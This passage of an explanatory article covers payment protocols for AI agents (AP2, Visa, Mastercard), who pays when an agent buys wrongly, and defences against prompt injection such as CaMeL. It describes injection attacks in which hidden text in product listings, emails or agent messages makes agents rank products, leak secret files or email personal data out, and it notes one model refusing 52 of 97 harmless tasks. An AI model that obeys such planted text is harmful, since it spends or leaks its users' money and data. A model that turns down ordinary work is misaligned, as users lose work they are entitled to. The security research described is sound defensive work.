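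Open mandates also don't fully prevent Ana from ending up with three tickets from three airlines. AP2 forbids the assistant to reuse an open mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, and ordinary software around the model is supposed to enforce this. The credential provider can see all the payment requests sent to it and may reject a second one, but AP2 doesn't require it to. Ana can limit the mandate to one card so that all the payment requests go to the same provider.

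For repeated purchases, such as a monthly train ticket, Ana can set a total budget, and whoever checks it must add up the earlier payments. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates last one hour, but a mandate to buy a ticket when the fare drops might have to last all week, and a hijacked assistant could use it at any time before it expires.

### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

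AP2 is designed to limit what an agent can do, so that no one has to trust the agent. Visa and Mastercard also decide which agents may take part.

In October 2025, Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare (Visa, 2025). Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes it as a way for shops to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots and web crawlers. The agent signs its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures, as in Web Bot Auth. The shop, or a company working for it, such as Cloudflare, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The signature covers the site's name and the page's path, and a tag marks the visit as browsing or paying.

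Visa handles purchase approval in a separate platform, Visa Intelligent Commerce. The user approves purchase instructions there, and the agent pays with a token that replaces the card number. Visa's network can then apply controls to the payment. Before an agent's operator can use the platform for real purchases, Visa requires it to join the Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa's token and passkey services, and to meet certification and security requirements.

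Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, also verifies agents and gives them tokens in place of card numbers. According to Mastercard, these tokens allow controls on individual transactions, and the scheme's data gives the shop an audit trail for disputes. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent, a specification it developed with Google for proving what the user authorized. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) describes a chain in which the card's issuer vouches for the user, the user authorizes the agent, and the agent makes the purchase. Pico points out that this chain proves that the agent had permission but not that it is trustworthy, a gap that Pico's own product is meant to fill.

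| | AP2 | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the agent | Nobody has to, though shops may accept only agents they trust | Visa, through its registry | Mastercard |
| What the parties sign | The airline signs the order, and the user or the agent's provider signs the mandates | The agent signs its web requests | The issuer, the user and the agent sign a chain of permissions |
| Where the spending limit is | In the open mandate | In the approved instructions and Visa's network controls | In the purchase intent and the token |

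These schemes can work together. Kaushik describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate the user's permission, and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it without relying on one company's logs. The FIDO Alliance is using both as a starting point for a common standard, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. The two card networks are also working with Ant International to make agent protocols interoperable, according to McConvey (2026) in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.

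The card networks' schemes are closer to ordinary use than AP2. Visa has offered its protocol to developers since its launch. AlgeriaTech, a regional news site, reports that Mastercard's agent payments are live in Southeast Asia. AP2's sample agents still use mock payment providers, and security researchers found no complete public deployment to test in August 2026. Many customers may also be reluctant to let agents pay for them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment.

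### Attacks before anyone signs

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in its input for an instruction. They treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker and rely on the signed limits to cap the damage. A hijacked assistant could choose a terrible flight for Ana, but it couldn't pay a company she hadn't listed or spend more than $400 on the ticket.

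Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested how easily a seller could influence a shopping agent's choice. They built an agent on AP2's first version, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With honest product descriptions, its rankings made sense in all ten runs. When one description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent obeyed in all ten runs, and the mandates were still valid. In six of those runs, the product clearly conflicted with the request.

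The test used one request, one inexpensive model and no real shoppers. A real shopper might have rejected the shoes on the approval screen, but that check is missing when an agent buys while its user sleeps. In ten further runs, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. A language model decided whose data to release in those runs, whereas AP2's current version requires ordinary code to do the checking.

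Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2, which had added purchases in the user's absence and defences against reused mandates. They listed 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol. To score a threat, they averaged a standard severity rating with a rating of how much the agent's features, such as autonomy and tool use, add to the risk. They then took off 3% because they had only demonstrations and no attacks on live systems. Manipulating what the assistant reads before anyone signs scored

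(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

out of 10. Eight threats reached 7, the threshold for high risk, in at least one type of deployment. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight on a system they had built themselves. The scores assume no safeguards, so they help to rank the threats but don't show how often an attack would succeed against a well-defended service.

The risk also depends on who else is involved. If Ana buys through a travel marketplace, her mandate may name only the marketplace, while a seller she has never heard of supplies the ticket. If the assistant and the airline's agent get their data from the same tool server, whoever controls that server can give both false data.

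### The wrong flight, within the limits

Suppose the assistant buys a $385 ticket to Lisbon while Ana is asleep, and the flight lands at three in the morning. She would never have chosen it. Compared with other disputes, the signed record helps her very little:

| What went wrong | What the record shows | Who is probably at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The airline charged more than it had offered | The airline signed a lower price | The airline |
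| The assistant paid $450 without asking | The payment exceeded Ana's signed limit | Whoever should have rejected it |
| Ana approved the wrong date | Her approval covers that date | Ana, unless the screen misled her |
| The assistant chose a flight she hates | Every signature is valid and every limit was met | The record doesn't settle it |

For the night flight, the record shows that the airline and the bank followed Ana's signed limits, but not whether those limits matched what she had asked for, because AP2's standard fields don't include her original words. If she had typed "nothing that lands at night" and the assistant left that out, the omission might appear only in the assistant's own logs. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that a dispute over an agent's purchase may require a record of what the consumer told the agent.

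AP2 is meant to give card networks evidence on which they can base liability rules, but it doesn't specify who pays. Its specification also doesn't cover how disputes are resolved or how long parties must keep the evidence.

Under existing law, Ana may have to pay for the purchase. US law limits a customer's losses from unauthorized card use, but a purchase by someone with the customer's authority doesn't count as unauthorized. Under the official commentary on the debit-card rules, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker use their card is liable even if that person spends more than the customer allowed, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person was no longer authorized. It is uncertain whether courts would treat software the same way. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court called the assistant a tool and not a person, though it was interpreting laws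 on computer access. A court that applied that view to payments could treat the purchase as Ana's own.

A signed limit could still help her if the assistant spent $900, because she could show that the bank's side had received her $400 limit and let the payment through anyway. For the night flight, she would have to rely on the airline's refund policy or make a claim against the assistant's company, whose terms of service may exclude such losses.

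The card networks may eventually write more specific rules. On September 1, 2026, EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, published a draft framework for purchases by agents. It would let the parties to a payment register the user's permission, track its status and retrieve it later. The draft also covers recurring purchases, where a shop needs to know whether a new order still falls within a permission the customer gave months earlier. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify the agent and to mark a payment as made by one. But the draft creates no new requirements for merchants, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*.

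## Does a verified channel tell the model whose words to follow?

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise her new mail, which includes a message from a hotel she has booked. The hotel's mail server has signed the message with its domain's key, so the assistant's software can check which domain sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. But the message quotes a question from another guest, who typed it into the hotel's website and included a line telling AI assistants to forward the reader's travel documents to an outside address. The signature is valid and covers the whole message, including the guest's line.

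### One stream of text

Each time an agent's program calls the model, it sends the user's request, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Markers in the sequence label some parts as the user's and others as a tool's output.

The program can make these labels accurate, but it can't ensure that the model will act on them. A mail server rejects a message with a bad signature because its code contains that rule. A model has no such rule; it has learned in training to give more weight to text with some labels than with others, and it may do so unreliably. The signature check happens before the hotel's message reaches the model, which receives at most a label recording the result.

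*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines prompt injection as a model obeying text that the agent was only supposed to read. The text may come from a fraudulent service, but genuine services also contain text written by strangers, such as reviews, advertisements, calendar invitations and shared documents. Even a tool's description can contain an injection, because the model reads it to decide when to use the tool. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) cites demonstrations by Invariant Labs, a security company, that extracted login keys and configuration files from the widely used applications Claude Desktop and Cursor.

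If the model follows the guest's line, it sends the program a request to forward Ana's documents. The program attaches a genuine token. The mail service authenticates the assistant, checks that Ana has allowed it to send mail, and sends the documents. The assistant has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it has used Ana's authority on behalf of someone who had none. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the request came from "Assistant for Ana", which does not include the guest.

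### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers used an internal AI tool to help steal about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's account of the attack. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer who was looking for a new job to download an "assignment" containing malware onto his work computer. On October 20, the attackers used that computer to reach the AI tool, and through the tool they compromised the computers of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets. One of those computers held a token for deploying software. On October 29, the attackers used credentials stolen from the other to run the script that began the theft. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that the FBI blames a North Korean group and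 that North Korea denies this.

The public reports don't explain what the attackers asked the tool to do, and none mentions prompt injection. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so they may simply have typed instructions that the tool treated as his. If the tool could reach his colleagues' computers and he had no right to, it was a confused deputy. If he already had that right, the tool was only a convenient route. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the tool was able to do more than it should have been.

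Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. The other steps, including the fake recruiter and the overly broad deployment permission, were familiar, and "none of it required a model", he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Authenticating the engineer's computer would not have stopped the attackers, because they were using that computer.

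### Ranked instructions and marked text

One response to injection is to train models to use the labels. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's standing instructions above the user's, and both above the output of tools. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicted a higher one, and rewarded it for answering as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Most developers of large models now use some form of this ranking.

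StruQ, a method that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published the same year, separates instructions from data more strictly. The program divides the two with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on examples where it had to ignore instructions in the data.

Other methods mark the text without retraining the model. In spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, the program marks all untrusted text, for example by putting an unusual character between the words, and tells the model not to follow any text marked this way. Signed prompts mark the trusted text instead. In a 2024 proposal by Xuchen Suo, software replaces sensitive words in the user's request, such as "delete", with code words that strangers don't know, and the model learns to act only on the code words.

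Despite the name, this is more like a password than a signature, because anyone who learns the code word can write it in an email. A program could verify a real signature on Ana's request before passing it on, which would stop a stranger from submitting a request as Ana. But the model could still obey the hotel guest, whose text arrives later as data.

These methods make known attacks succeed less often, but they protect poorly against attackers who adapt. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including StruQ and spotlighting, with methods tuned to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

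### How models tell who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributes each token to. They used identical passages with different labels to keep the classifier from relying on writing style.

They then gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a conversation about gardening that included a user's questions and a model's private reasoning. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. When the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's, the style of those passages outweighed the label. The average probability that they were the model's reasoning was still 85%, and the probability that they came from the user was only 2%.

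Confusion about the source of a text affects what agents do. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. Plain commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, 56% to 70% of attempts succeeded. In a separate chat test, such imitations succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when the same argument was rewritten in a different style. Across 1,000 further attempts to steal data from agents, the success rate was 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the source and 70% where it found the most.

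The models in these tests, including o4-mini and the GPT-5 family, date from 2025, and newer ones resist standard attacks better. But the result explains why a model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still fail against a new attack. It may have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track who wrote what.

### CaMeL

Another approach is to assume that the model may be fooled and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent into two models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted content.

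Suppose Ana says, "Marta emailed me her new address. Send her my itinerary." The planning model could write this short program, which follows the form of an example by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLoT*:

```
mail = search_email("Marta new address")
address = ask_reader("Find Marta's address", mail, EmailAddress)
itinerary = read_file("lisbon.pdf")
send_email(address, itinerary)
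```

CaMeL handles it like this:

1. The planning model sees Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes the whole plan before anything runs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. The reading model extracts the address from the emails. It has no tools and can return only a value of the requested type, here an email address.
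4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy to the labels and allows or refuses the call.

A stranger's email can't add a step to this plan, because the planning model never reads it. But it can make the reading model return the wrong address, and the plan would then send Ana's itinerary to the stranger. The labels are there to prevent this:

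| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| address | The emails, through the reading model | Ana and the people who sent or received them |
| itinerary | Ana's files | Ana |

A sensible policy would let private files go only to people who are allowed to read them, or to an address that Ana supplied. The interpreter would block a call to send the itinerary to an address taken from an email, whichever model was fooled. It would allow the same call if Ana had typed the address herself.

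Verified channels matter here because the interpreter can act on the identities they verify. If the assistant's software has authenticated Ana's login, it can safely label her request as hers. If the software skips certificate checks when contacting her file store, an impostor's file will carry the label "Ana's files", and the policy will treat it as trusted.

### Gaps in the labels

Labels that follow only the data can miss some leaks. For example, a plan might read a private note and then send a stranger "yes" if the note mentions surgery and "no" if it doesn't. Both words come from the trusted plan, so their labels are clean, yet the stranger learns whether the note mentions surgery. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a plan that branches like this to show that such labels don't protect every plan. CaMeL's strict mode also labels whatever depends on the choice of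 branch. This is meant to prevent such leaks, but it also makes the interpreter refuse more harmless calls.

CaMeL's policies also apply to only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No check on a single call can guarantee this. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a model of all its possible paths and checks them against such rules before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can repair the plan.

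### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without CaMeL.

The loss can be larger on other tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave five models industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format to make CaMeL work reasonably well.

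CaMeL doesn't work for errands whose steps are in untrusted text. If Ana says, "Do whatever the hotel's email asks me to do before I arrive," the planning model can't write the steps in advance. A person can tell that sending an arrival time is reasonable and sending a passport scan to a strange address is not, but CaMeL gives the planning model no chance to make that judgement.

Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are another difficult case, because the planner has to plan in advance for every pop-up and missing button. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long plans with many alternatives, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of ordinary agents that use frontier models. A false page element, such as a malicious link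 disguised as a cookie notice, could still send an agent down the wrong branch. Policies do little to prevent this, because rules need actions with a clear meaning, such as "send an email", rather than "click at this point".

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent had the records summarised and included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model received the hostile instruction as trusted text and added a step that emailed the data to an outside address.

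Authentication between the agents would not have prevented this. The message did come from the coordinating agent, and the notification agent was right to accept instructions from it. But the message no longer showed that part of it came from somebody else. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

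Their remedy divides each message into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they pass to the next agent. To test it, they split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and made 949 attack attempts on each model in each setting. The table shows the share that succeeded:

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | With divided messages |
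|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These tests applied no policies to the labels, so they measure only the separation of planning from reading, not whether CaMeL keeps a false address out of a legitimate email. Dividing the messages lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

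The best models may still need CaMeL despite their results in the first column. The attacks came from a fixed public set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive testing elsewhere has broken every frontier model it covered. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability more than caution, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and would have had similar trouble with an attacker's.

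### Keeping credentials away from the model

Most agents don't run anything like CaMeL. A simpler and more common measure is Kasselman and colleagues' rule of keeping credentials away from the model.

This rule is hard to follow in practice. The OpenID Foundation's group noted in March 2026 that most language model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access. Some companies therefore run a gateway solely to keep those keys away from their agents. The agent must also be unable to access the gateway's files and settings.

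If the rule holds, a stranger who hijacks Ana's assistant can't steal the token and use it next week from another computer, and stopping the assistant ends the attack. But until then, the program applies the token to whatever the model requests.

While the hijacked assistant is running, it can therefore do anything that Ana's permissions allow, such as forward her mail, delete it, or buy the wrong ticket for less than $400. It could also leak what it has read by putting the text into the address of a web page it requests, which needs no credential. Keeping a credential secret doesn't limit how long its permissions last, either. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group had seen companies store four-month tokens in vaults for their agents to use, and a vault will supply such a token even if the agent has been hijacked.

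The group concludes that defences inside the model are not enough, because even a model that resisted every injection would be dangerous with excessive privileges. The possible damage depends on what the agent can do in the same session. Willison has warned against combining access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. Ana's assistant has to read strangers' web pages to compare fares, but it doesn't need her mail. Its operator can run the comparison in a separate process that has no access to the mailbox and returns only an airline, a flight number and a price.
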